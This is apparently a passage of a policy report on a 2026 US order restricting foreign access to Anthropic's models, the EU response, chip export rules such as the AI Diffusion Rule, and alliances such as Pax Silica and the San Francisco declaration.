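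The comparison is helpful but imperfect. The exclusion concerns foreigners inside the United States, and a company that sends object code abroad may still need a licence, so the comparison fits a German student in Ohio better than the hospital in Lyon. Distillation may also be easier than reverse engineering, but it still takes an enormous number of questions. The risk therefore justifies limits on suspicious bulk use and checks on rival developers, but not barring a hospital that asks a few hundred questions about its own network.

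The government's theory has another problem, because the export rules exempt software that a company has made widely available. If using Fable 5 over the internet counts as receiving it, Anthropic had already released it to the general public on 9 June. The government could answer that customers never got a copy they could pass on, but that would come close to admitting that Anthropic had released nothing.

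### Other legal routes, and a lawsuit without a ruling

BIS could have put the models on its control list instead. The only entry that would have covered model weights came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration had abandoned. Mayer Brown suggests a temporary list category for items that BIS has not yet classified. Listing the models would have required BIS to publish the technical features that made a model dangerous, so every developer could have checked its own models against them.

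The Treasury's sanctions powers cover some services that export law does not. American sanctions on Russia, for example, already restrict certain cloud services. But the emergency powers law behind these sanctions protects the flow of "informational materials", and a model's answers may well count as such materials. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American litigation software company, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. Legion used Fable 5 in its product and had employees in Canada. It argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The Changji Esquel case had left room for a claim that BIS clearly exceeded its statutory powers. Legion also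 invoked the protection for informational materials.

Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. The government therefore never had to defend its reading of "release" before a judge. It could use the same reading again, and any short order might end before a court can rule on it.

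### The reaction in Brussels and London

On 14 June Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said that emergency measures of this kind "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). The next day Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026).

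The order treated foreigners worse than Americans, but the worldwide shutdown hid the difference for the first two weeks. From 26 June, the government was willing to trust individual Europeans with Mythos 5 as long as they worked for an approved American organisation. A French engineer at an approved American company could use the model, but a French company defending a power grid could not.

By 25 June the Commission had held talks with the White House, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Anthropic wanted to restore access but could not do so on its own, so an agreement with the company would not have been enough. Britain sought its own exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that a source told the Telegraph this had "zero chance", and that US officials indicated they were more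 likely to lift the restrictions for everyone. US officials lifted the restrictions for everyone within days.

In France and the Netherlands, politicians from the centre to the far right called for European AI. *Dependence Day?* (2026), from the government-backed French AI and Digital Council, described the cut-off as a step towards making such "kill switches" normal. *The Anthropic episode*, a commentary from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, countered that the dependence extends well beyond Europe and that customers lost two models, not Anthropic's whole service. Both points are fair, but a European company that had built a product on Fable 5 would have been no better off because companies in Japan had the same problem.

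### When ENISA got access

News reports differ on whether ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was already using Mythos when the order arrived. The Next Web's June article listed it among the organisations that lost access. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* also measures the delay from an earlier grant of access.

Anthropic invited ENISA to join its programme after meeting Commission officials in San Francisco on 29 May. In early June an ENISA official confirmed that the agency did not yet have active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Pisonero Hernández reported in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* that the two sides still had to agree on secure arrangements. On 1 July, after Lutnick had withdrawn the order, the Commission said that the invitation had still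 not led to "effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

The Commission announced on 10 September that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Access came more than three months after the offer, and the order was in force for only 18 days of that time. It interrupted the negotiations at an awkward moment, but it cannot by itself explain the delay.

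ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence. Neither ENISA nor Britain's AI Security Institute got the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine. OpenAI gave ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra much faster, within about a week of its release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A European agency can therefore wait a long time for an American model even when no export order is in force.

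### Whom a nationality rule stops

If Anthropic had been able to check passports and had applied the order exactly, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 and looking for ways around its safeguards. So could a foreign citizen with permanent residence in the United States. A British analyst on a work visa in California would have lost access, even if her job was to protect American hospitals.

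The rule would have stopped a Chinese intelligence officer who registered honestly, but a professional could have used a stolen American account or recruited an American to open one. The rule would therefore have worked best against people who did not try to evade it, most of whom were harmless.

Lutnick's stated concern was foreign intelligence services. A nationality rule makes some sense against them, since it at least makes their access slower and riskier. It makes much less sense against catastrophic misuse, because if the bypass really did give users a cyber weapon, the government had no good reason to let American users keep it. Anthropic's worldwide shutdown fit that danger better than the order did, but only because the company could not obey the order more precisely.

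The letter of 26 June was closer to a sensible misuse rule because the government approved particular organisations and let their foreign employees work with the model. It also released Mythos 5 before Fable 5, although Mythos 5 had weaker safeguards. Releasing them in that sequence makes sense if the danger depends on who uses a model and not only on the model itself. The letter's flaw was that every approved organisation was American.

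In the meantime, cyber defenders lost access to Mythos, their best tool. Anthropic had opened it to more than 150 organisations earlier in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Nearly 150 security leaders eventually signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order. Its organiser, the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, told Axios he feared a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research" (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

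Nobody has published an estimate of how many repairs the shutdown delayed. If weaker models could find the same flaws as Fable 5, as Anthropic argued, defenders could use those models instead, which limits the harm from losing Fable 5. Mythos 5 was harder to replace. By Anthropic's account, it was better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model, and its users were organisations the company had already vetted. The order therefore harmed defence most by cutting off Mythos 5, for which the risk of misuse was probably lowest.

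### The American framework for new models

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed the executive order that rejected compulsory licences for frontier models and invited developers to share them voluntarily. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA had 60 days to develop a test of models' hacking ability and a framework for early access, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress (2026), a left-leaning think tank.

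Participation is voluntary, but Kessler told the House committee that companies understand BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they do not follow the executive order's path. A company that cannot afford to lose its main product for 18 days has a strong reason to cooperate. If it challenged an order in court, the government's case would be weak, but the company would lose revenue while it waited for a ruling.

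This arrangement lets officials respond to a dangerous model within hours, without waiting for Congress to write a law for a technology that changes every few months. But developers and allies cannot see what standard a model has to meet. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply equally to everyone. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

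The company has also proposed a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure four things:

- how much the bypass adds to what a user could do with existing tools;
- how many different kinds of attack it makes possible;
- how much work an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily other people can find or obtain it.

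If Anthropic's account is right, the June bypass would score low on the first two. With an agreed scale, officials and the company would at least have argued about the same questions, though the scale would not have settled whether that account was right. The government would also have found it harder to treat one developer's bypass as an emergency and ignore a similar one at another developer. But developers have an interest in setting a high threshold, so outsiders would need to do some of the scoring.

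### The European action plan

The European Commission published its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 7 July, a week after the order ended. Officials had been under pressure to produce a strategy since Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and the American controls added urgency, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission announces new action plan to confront cybersecurity challenges*.

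The plan contains nine measures but no new legislation, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*. The Commission wants to make frontier models safe and available for European defenders, prepare the EU's cybersecurity organisations for AI, and build up European AI. It will expand the EU's ability to evaluate models before release and set criteria for independent evaluators. The Commission and ENISA are also drafting a blueprint for "structured access", in which approved users get a powerful model under agreed conditions. Techzine reports that a secure testing platform should be ready by the end of 2026.

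These measures address a weakness on the European side. Part of the delay over Mythos came from the need to agree on secure arrangements for ENISA, and a ready-made platform could shorten the next negotiation. An American official would also find it easier to approve access for a European agency that can show who will use the model and how the agency will protect it.

The plan cannot guarantee access, however. Since 2 August, the Commission has had power under the AI Act to demand access to the most advanced models on the EU market, but Washington could forbid a developer to provide it. Anthropic would then face the same kind of conflict as ASML under the Blocking Statute, because Brussels would be demanding access that Washington had prohibited. The company's servers, staff and most of its legal exposure are in the United States, so it would probably obey Washington.

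## What it takes to be a trusted partner: chips, alliances and conditions

Washington can block access to AI models even where EU law lets the Commission demand it. What Europeans can buy or use therefore depends partly on whether US officials regard them as trusted partners. A trusted partner is a country or company that a government allows to receive restricted technology under conditions, which the government can change. It can also withdraw access.

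Alliances have a firmer basis. NATO's members have promised by treaty to help defend one another, and the treaty has no procedure for demoting a member. But it gives nobody a right to buy American chips. In the EU's single market, companies can generally sell a product in every member state once it is lawfully on sale in one, and a buyer in Warsaw has the same rights as a buyer in Munich.

NATO membership, EU membership and easy access to advanced AI chips do not always go together. Poland is in both NATO and the EU, while Ireland is in the EU but not in NATO. In January 2025 the US government decided to let Ireland buy the chips almost freely but to cap Poland's purchases.

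### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule a week before President Biden left office and gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the rule created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips but relaxed it for some destinations. It sorted countries into three tiers.

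| Tier | EU members in it | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden | No cap for companies based in Tier 1 countries |
| 2 | The other 17 | A national cap, with extra room for approved operators and small orders |
| 3 | None (China, Russia and other arms-embargoed countries) | Refusal by default |

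BIS set the caps in units of processing performance, so newer chips would have used up an allowance faster than older ones. The caps allowed each Tier 2 country the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips from 2025 to 2027. Orders of up to roughly 1,700 H100s a year did not count towards the cap, and a government could double its allowance by signing a security agreement with Washington.

A data centre operator could also apply to BIS for advance approval as a "validated end user", which required a security review. An approved American or German operator could place up to 7% of its worldwide AI computing power in any one Tier 2 country. Microsoft could have built a large data centre near Warsaw this way, while a Polish competitor without approval had to share the national cap with everyone else.

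The rule also introduced the first export control on model weights. It covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken at least 10²⁶ computing operations. That is ten times the threshold in the Treasury's rules on investment in Chinese AI companies. An H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training, so a Tier 2 country that put its whole allowance of 50,000 into one project could have reached the threshold in about two months. The caps would therefore have limited how many such models a country could train and how far past the threshold it could go, but they would not have stopped it from training one.

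The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) partly by the risk of catastrophic misuse. It cited American intelligence assessments that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and could support powerful cyber attacks. One example was a model trained on chemical or biological data, which could give non-experts protocols and help them troubleshoot. BIS also listed military and intelligence uses, and human-rights violations such as mass surveillance, among its reasons for the rule.

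The tiers are much better suited to the rule's military aim than to preventing misuse by non-experts. A cap makes it harder for a Chinese company to collect tens of thousands of chips through intermediaries in other countries. A small group planning an attack does not need chips on that scale, and it could most easily use published weights, which the rule exempted. The control on closed weights is a more plausible way to prevent misuse, because a thief could run the stolen model without the developer's filters. Its success depends on how well a data centre guards the weights, not on whether the data centre is in Prague or Paris.

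### How the tiers divided the single market

Suppose a German distributor had imported a thousand H100s and wanted to sell them to a data centre in Prague. This would have been an ordinary sale between two member states under EU law, but a re-export from Tier 1 to Tier 2 under American law, so the distributor would have needed to check whether the order required a licence or counted towards the Czech cap. EU free-movement rules bind the member states and cannot require the US government to treat a buyer in Prague like one in Munich. The distributor would have followed the American rules, for the same reasons as ASML.

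Building its data centre in Bavaria would not have helped the Czech company, because BIS considered where a company and its parent had their headquarters as well as where the chips would go. The rule therefore also interfered with the right of EU companies to set up in any member state. Investors would have had a reason to prefer German or French companies to Czech or Polish ones, however good their security was.

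In December 2024 the EU chose Finland, Germany, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg, Spain and Sweden to host publicly funded AI computing centres. The US rule then placed two of them, Greece and Luxembourg, in Tier 2. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) told BIS that the rule treated EU members and NATO allies unequally and created tension in a partnership on which both sides' security depends.

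Member states differ in how well they enforce export controls, and chips can leave the EU from any of them, which BIS could have cited to defend its distinction. But goods move freely inside the EU, so if smugglers export through the member state with the weakest enforcement, a cap on Poland does little while a buyer in a favoured state such as Germany can order without limit. Treating the EU as one unit, with common checks at its external border, would have fitted both the risk and the market better, but it would have required the member states to enforce the rules to a similar standard.

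On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply it and indicated that a replacement would follow, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records. The department said the rule would have burdened American companies, held back innovation, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

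Europeans had pressed the second point. According to Export Compliance Daily's *US-EU Trade Framework Includes Export Control, Chip Purchase Commitments*, Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said the rule was "one of the first issues" he had raised in trade talks, and that the members in the lower group "were not happy about it at all". American chip companies had also lobbied against the rule, so it is hard to say how much his complaint contributed.

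### What Europe accepted in August 2025

Three months later the two sides published the terms of a trade deal. In the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), the EU says it plans to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips for its computing centres. It also plans to align its technology security requirements with American ones and keep them aligned, to prevent sensitive technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". The United States will "endeavour to facilitate" the chip exports once those requirements are in place.

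Europe therefore has to act first, in return for an American promise to try. The German Marshall Fund (2025) points out that the framework is not legally binding. The EU itself also does not buy most of the chips that go into European data centres, so the $40 billion is largely a forecast of what companies and publicly funded centres will order. The forecast is plausible, since the five "AI gigafactories" in the Tech Sovereignty Package would hold 500,000 advanced chips between them, which would cost $20 billion at $40,000 each.

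The security requirements matter more than the sum. The US government already claims jurisdiction over American chips wherever they are, but it has few inspectors in Europe. If member states adopt matching requirements, European customs officers and prosecutors will help enforce American policy on where the chips may go. Šefčovič did not object to this. He said US officials wanted to be sure that chips sold to Europe would stay there, and that many European buyers were ready to guarantee it. The South China Morning Post concluded that Washington had dropped its limits on which member states could buy chips, but still expected to control where the chips ended up.

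Another clause commits both sides to cooperate on export controls and on reviews of inbound and outbound investment. Progress has been slow in Europe, where in June 2026 stricter screening of foreign takeovers was still a proposal and reviews of outbound investment were voluntary. There has been more progress on a clause about other countries' restrictions on critical minerals, as the joint statement with Japan followed in February 2026.

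It is not clear how much of the $40 billion European buyers have spent. The promise of access was still unsettled in early June 2026, when the Commission told member states it would ask Washington to confirm that the EU could buy advanced chips without export restrictions, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*. The Commission also described this access as "guaranteed" by the August statement, although that statement contains only an undertaking to "endeavour".

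### What replaced the tiers

BIS did draft a successor. In early March 2026, Bloomberg and other outlets described a leaked proposal that would have sorted buyers by the number of chips they wanted instead of by country. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), an analysis from Shanghai, sets out the reported steps:

- **Fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips:** an exemption from individual licensing, on conditions such as checks on the customer.
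- **From 1,000 to 200,000:** approval from the US government before the seller could apply for a licence, probably with disclosure of the data centre's purpose and customers, and inspections on site.
- **More than 200,000 for one owner:** security assurances from the buyer's government, and matching investment in American AI.

This would have ended the unequal treatment of member states by putting all of them under American review. A European gigafactory with 100,000 chips would have fallen in the middle group. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, thought the draft could help stop chips from being diverted, but objected that its global scope suggested the administration wanted leverage over allies more than security. A White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect the president's policy, and by 13 March the administration had withdrawn it.

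No single rule has replaced the tiers. BIS returned to its older regional controls, which generally allow companies to ship advanced chips to buyers in the EU without an individual licence, unless a Chinese company is behind the purchase. The November 2026 rule on remote access did not extend the licence requirement to any European country, but it applies to European data centres that sell significant computing power to Chinese companies.

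For other buyers, the administration has negotiated country by country. In November 2025 it let two companies, one in Saudi Arabia and one in the United Arab Emirates, buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The Emirates had accepted American security conditions, including the removal of Huawei equipment. It had also committed to invest about $1.4 trillion in US energy and AI projects over ten years, which a poorer country with equally good security could not have offered.

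The Commerce Department also began to promote exports. On 16 March 2026 it announced a new phase of the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of American companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data storage, models, security and applications. The Commerce Secretary selects the groups in consultation with other departments. A European buyer might welcome a working system from one supplier, but would then depend on American companies at every layer, even where a European product exists.

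### Pax Silica and the French objection

In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Early signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Britain, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The EU and the Netherlands were absent, according to Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China*.

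The *Pax Silica Declaration* is a short statement of shared aims. The signatories "endeavor to provide" trusted partners with access to the full range of AI technology, and they list "frontier foundation models" among the sectors. They also consider it important to cooperate in protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure from "undue access, influence, or control". The declaration does not define a trusted partner or explain how a country could lose that status. Press reports describe Pax Silica as a way to coordinate export controls, but the declaration does not use the term "export control".

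Sweden, Finland and Greece signed on to Pax Silica on their own, which put pressure on the EU to join before more member states did the same. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands also wanted the EU to join, so that it would deal with Washington as a bloc. France resisted, presenting the initiative as an attempt to colonise Europe, according to Bertuzzi in *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*.

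On 27 March 2026 the member states' ambassadors failed to authorise the Commission to negotiate. Paulic's *Semiconductors* reports that the French worried that an organisation governed from Washington would serve mainly American economic interests. France denied that it was alone, counting seven other governments that also wanted clarification and challenged the Americans' refusal to negotiate, according to Agence Europe's *'Pax Silica' and semi-conductors* (2026).

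The Commission then obtained answers from Washington and assured the member states that the declaration would not be legally binding. It would keep the Council informed and seek its guidance, and the EU would remain free to make its own rules. Export controls and investment screening would continue under existing EU law. These assurances addressed the legal part of the French objection, but they could not change who had founded the initiative or which companies design the chips.

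The ambassadors approved EU participation without discussion on 3 June, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US 'Pax silica' initiative* (2026). The Commission was due to present its Tech Sovereignty Package the same day. A senior Commission official travelled to the United States on 23 June to sign, a spokesman confirmed in Adnkronos' *EU, 'Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today'* (2026), and the Commission announced the signature two days later. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) argued that international cooperation would contribute to the EU's technological sovereignty.

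When the EU joined a declaration about giving trusted partners access to frontier models, a US order still barred every foreign national from accessing two of Anthropic's models. The Commerce Department lifted the order a week later but kept its power to withdraw access, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

*Binding Without Debating* (2026), an essay on the German constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, criticises the EU for joining Pax Silica without a prior debate in the European Parliament or a published impact assessment. The Commission can reply that a declaration without legal force needs neither. That is reasonable as long as the declaration isn't used as a basis for later policy. If officials later cite it to justify chip security rules or restrictions on Chinese suppliers, the policy will have been chosen without a debate in the Parliament.

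By the summer Pax Silica had 24 member countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Critics found it unfocused and noted that Canada and Mexico were absent. At the June summit, nearly three dozen countries also signed a separate declaration favouring "pro-growth" AI policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Some of the European unease arises because a country that joins to secure its chip supply may next be asked to loosen its AI law.

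### The San Francisco declaration

On 15 November 2026 the United States signed a broader text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, with nine partners: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the Emirates and Britain. The AI Diffusion Rule had placed five of them (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the Emirates) in its capped tier. Germany and the Netherlands, which it had placed in the favoured tier, were not among the first signatories. These countries' standing in Washington had changed in less than two years without any treaty being signed or broken.

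The declaration protects two kinds of asset, described by Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF*. Sensitive technologies include software, materials, components and manufacturing knowledge, above all where they could give a hostile actor a military or intelligence advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, logistics, communications, energy and the digital platforms that connect them. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, presents the aim as stopping the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. The signatories plan five working groups:

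- policies that favour innovation;
- the use of advanced AI in industry;
- cooperation on supply chains;
- secure industrial hubs;
- technology security and resilience.

The declaration does not create a common control list or a binding restriction on exports to China, according to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the Financial Times and Euronews. The declaration also leaves open how governments will carry out their commitments. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much Congress had approved or the department had spent.

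A planned State Department project shows how conditional trust might work in daily trade. The department invited bids for a system, starting in Panama, that would verify cargo cryptographically, use AI to assess its risk and speed qualifying shipments through customs. Inspectors could then concentrate on suspicious containers. But somebody has to decide which shipments qualify, and Bureaucracy Times asks how a company could correct an error or challenge its exclusion.

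European governments raised similar concerns about the declaration. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) lists vague definitions, a dispute over the word "superintelligence" and risks to the EU's regulatory autonomy. Some member states asked for objective criteria, since broad terms would let Washington decide later what they cover. For example, the Chinese state company COSCO controls the Greek port of Piraeus, and Washington could cite a declaration on protecting ports to demand that Greece limit COSCO's role before receiving more chips. No such demand has been reported, but the text would give a Greek minister little basis for resisting one.

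The dispute over "superintelligence" began in September, when President Trump announced that the United States would rename artificial intelligence "super intelligence". He also rejected international control of it as a "globalist scheme", according to CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026). Elsewhere, the word means AI far beyond human ability. The EU's AI Act regulates "artificial intelligence", so a commitment about "super intelligence" could have been read as covering much less, or something else. The Commission asked for an explanation in the text, and the final version has a footnote defining the term as artificial intelligence for some participants.

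On 11 November the member states authorised the Commission to negotiate, but it still had no mandate to sign when the ceremony took place four days later. American officials expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission to sign that week. It is unclear whether any of them did. The Bureaucracy Times article, written on 17 November and published on 3 December, still named only the original ten.

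### Who hears first about a weakness in encryption

Trusted partners may also receive warnings before other countries do. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards for "post-quantum" encryption, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

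The companies told the US government first. On 2 December, three days before the public statement, the US National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to the new standards. The US government also briefed Britain, whose cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms now in use, according to The Record.

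This order follows intelligence ties more closely than trade. Britain has left the EU but belongs to the Five Eyes, a group of English-speaking countries that routinely share intelligence. It is unclear whether American officials or the companies also briefed ENISA, the Commission or national agencies in the EU before the announcement. A lack of public statements from these EU bodies would prove little, since agencies often keep such briefings secret.

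European banks and hospitals use much the same encryption as American ones, so they share the danger. They can follow the public advice and switch to the new standards without knowing the details, but an agency that knows which algorithms are weak can replace those first and check whether an attacker has already used the flaw. There is still a strong case for secrecy, because a method for breaking encryption would be useful to any hostile state or criminal who obtained it, and each additional government that is told increases the chance of a leak. That is a reason to tell few people, but not a reason to include a British official and exclude a Dutch or French one.

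The EU's structure makes it a harder partner to brief. Member states remain responsible for national security, so Washington might tell the German agency and forbid it to share the information. ENISA would then know less than one of the governments it advises. A small member state with no close intelligence relationship with the United States might learn of the problem from the newspapers.

### Influence from inside or a deeper dependence

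The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* contrasts two views of the EU's decision to join. Supporters see it as a realistic form of sovereignty. Europe cannot make enough advanced chips itself, they argue, so it should help shape the rules from inside. Critics think the EU has tied itself to American technology and export rules in return for a place in a group that Washington set up.

There is little evidence so far that joining Pax Silica has given the EU influence over US policy. The Commission obtained written assurances before it joined and a footnote in November. These protect EU law from being reinterpreted but did not change what the US government does. Washington changed course on the AI Diffusion Rule before Pax Silica existed, after the EU had raised the rule in ordinary trade talks. Membership has not exempted Dutch machines from the MATCH Act. In June, the Commerce Department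 lifted its order on Anthropic's models for the whole world at once, so countries outside Pax Silica gained as much as the EU did.

It may be too early to expect more, since the working groups are new. A European official who sits in one might learn of an American rule while it is still a draft, though there would be little public evidence of this kind of influence. Early notice would be valuable, because European governments learned of the leaked proposal of March 2026 from the press.

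The critics are right about the dependence, though signing the declaration did little to cause it. If France had kept the EU out, it would still need Nvidia's chips, and BIS could still restrict them. The purchases could add more to the dependence, because a European operator that fills a data centre with American chips also writes its software for them and trains its engineers on them, which makes changing supplier more expensive every year.

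Washington could use that dependence more quickly with some technologies than with others. Europeans lost access to Fable 5 in one evening. Chips already installed in Europe would keep running after an export ban, so a data centre would decline over several years as its owner went without replacements and newer chips. That would give the EU time to negotiate. It would have less time if Congress required chips to report their location, as the proposed Chip Security Act would, and suppliers later used the same link to disable them. The technical details of any security requirements therefore deserve as much European attention as the diplomatic wording.

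Joining on the present terms is defensible because it requires little of the EU and leaves its laws intact, but it would be a mistake to treat trusted-partner status as a guarantee of supply. The EU could ask for better terms: the same treatment for all 27 members, advance notice and reasons before the United States withdraws the status, and continued support for equipment that European buyers have already paid for. The Commission has something to offer in exchange, because the US government wants European customs officers to keep American chips from reaching China.

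## Whether coordinated controls work, and which forums could carry them

European customs officers can help keep American chips out of China only if the two governments agree on what to look for and share what they find. Governments use "coordination" for several degrees of agreement, each harder to reach than the one before:

- **Exchanging information:** they tell each other about planned rules, suspicious buyers and refused sales.
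- **Matching lists:** they require a licence for the same items.
- **Matching licence decisions:** they refuse the same buyers.
- **Joint enforcement:** they share evidence, investigate cases together and press other countries to act.

Matching lists alone can achieve little. If Germany and the United States both list a machine tool but only one refuses a Chinese buyer, the buyer still gets the tool from the other.

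| Forum | Furthest degree reached | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU–US Trade and Technology Council | Exchanging information | No meeting since April 2024 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Matching lists | Minor changes only |
| Australia Group | Matching lists, with consultation on refused sales | Working |
| Dutch, Japanese and American understanding of 2023 | Partly matching lists | Informal, with unpublished terms |
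| Coalition against Russia | Matching lists and some joint enforcement | Less coordinated since 2025 |
| Paris Call | A promise to share alerts about AI incidents | One month old, without the United States |

### The Trade and Technology Council

The EU and the United States created the Trade and Technology Council in 2021 so that American cabinet members and European commissioners would meet regularly. One of its ten working groups dealt with export controls. At the first meeting, in Pittsburgh, the two sides agreed to consult each other, where appropriate, before adopting controls outside the multilateral regimes.

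The working group proved useful a few months later, because its officials already knew one another when they had to prepare controls against Russia. It did much less on China. Rogowsky, a trade economist, points out in a study of G7 coordination that BIS imposed its chip controls in October 2022 without prior agreement from allies. Washington then negotiated directly with the Dutch and Japanese governments, and the three settled for a "mutual understanding" instead of a formal commitment.

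The council was poorly suited to that negotiation because the Commission represented the EU there but could not license ASML's machines. The council last met in April 2024. Calcara and Meyers think it is unlikely to return in its previous form and doubt that the present US leadership wants a replacement.

### Wassenaar and the other regimes

Wassenaar's 42 members still meet and update their lists. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), they revised entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and removed certain temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer have military significance. The changes did not include the quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment that many members had wanted to add. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* attributes the failure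 to agree on several additions to a Russian veto.

At the council's January 2024 meeting, American and European officials discussed whether to exclude Russia from Wassenaar or carry on without its involvement, an idea that WorldECR (2024) calls "Wassenaar minus one". Excluding Russia would be subject to the same consensus rule. Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024) reports that EU ministers committed that May to work on adding the blocked controls to EU law. The Commission added them in 2025. Wassenaar's next plenary was due in December 2026.

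Two other regimes struggle even with routine business. The Missile Technology Control Regime held no plenary in 2025 because its members could not agree on a chair, and nine EU member states have waited years to join it, according to the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The Nuclear Suppliers Group could not agree on a chair for its next plenary.

The Australia Group, the regime that deals most directly with catastrophic misuse, works better than the one that covers chips. Russia has never belonged to the Australia Group. Its members met in Sydney in July 2025 and discussed chemical and biological terrorism as well as enforcement cases. They also commit to consulting one another before approving a sale that another member has refused, which brings them close to matching licence decisions.

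### BIS's reduced capacity and the Paris Call

A forum also needs officials who can negotiate technical details. CSIS doubts that BIS, after cutting travel and losing staff, could run another negotiation like the one with the Dutch and Japanese. A related problem is that the Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than BIS, wrote the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," said a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

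On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

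The alerts could still help, because a signatory company that found a dangerous bypass in its model could warn European governments directly. They would not have to wait for the US government's account, as they did in June. But the Commerce Department could forbid the company to share the technical details, and the Call gives European governments no way to prevent that.

### The controls on Russia

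The United States and the EU came closest to full coordination after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Within days they, Britain, Japan and others restricted largely the same goods. BIS applied its foreign direct product rule to Russia but exempted countries that adopted similar controls. A German exporter of covered goods could therefore deal with German officials alone, which gave Germany a reason to match the American rules.

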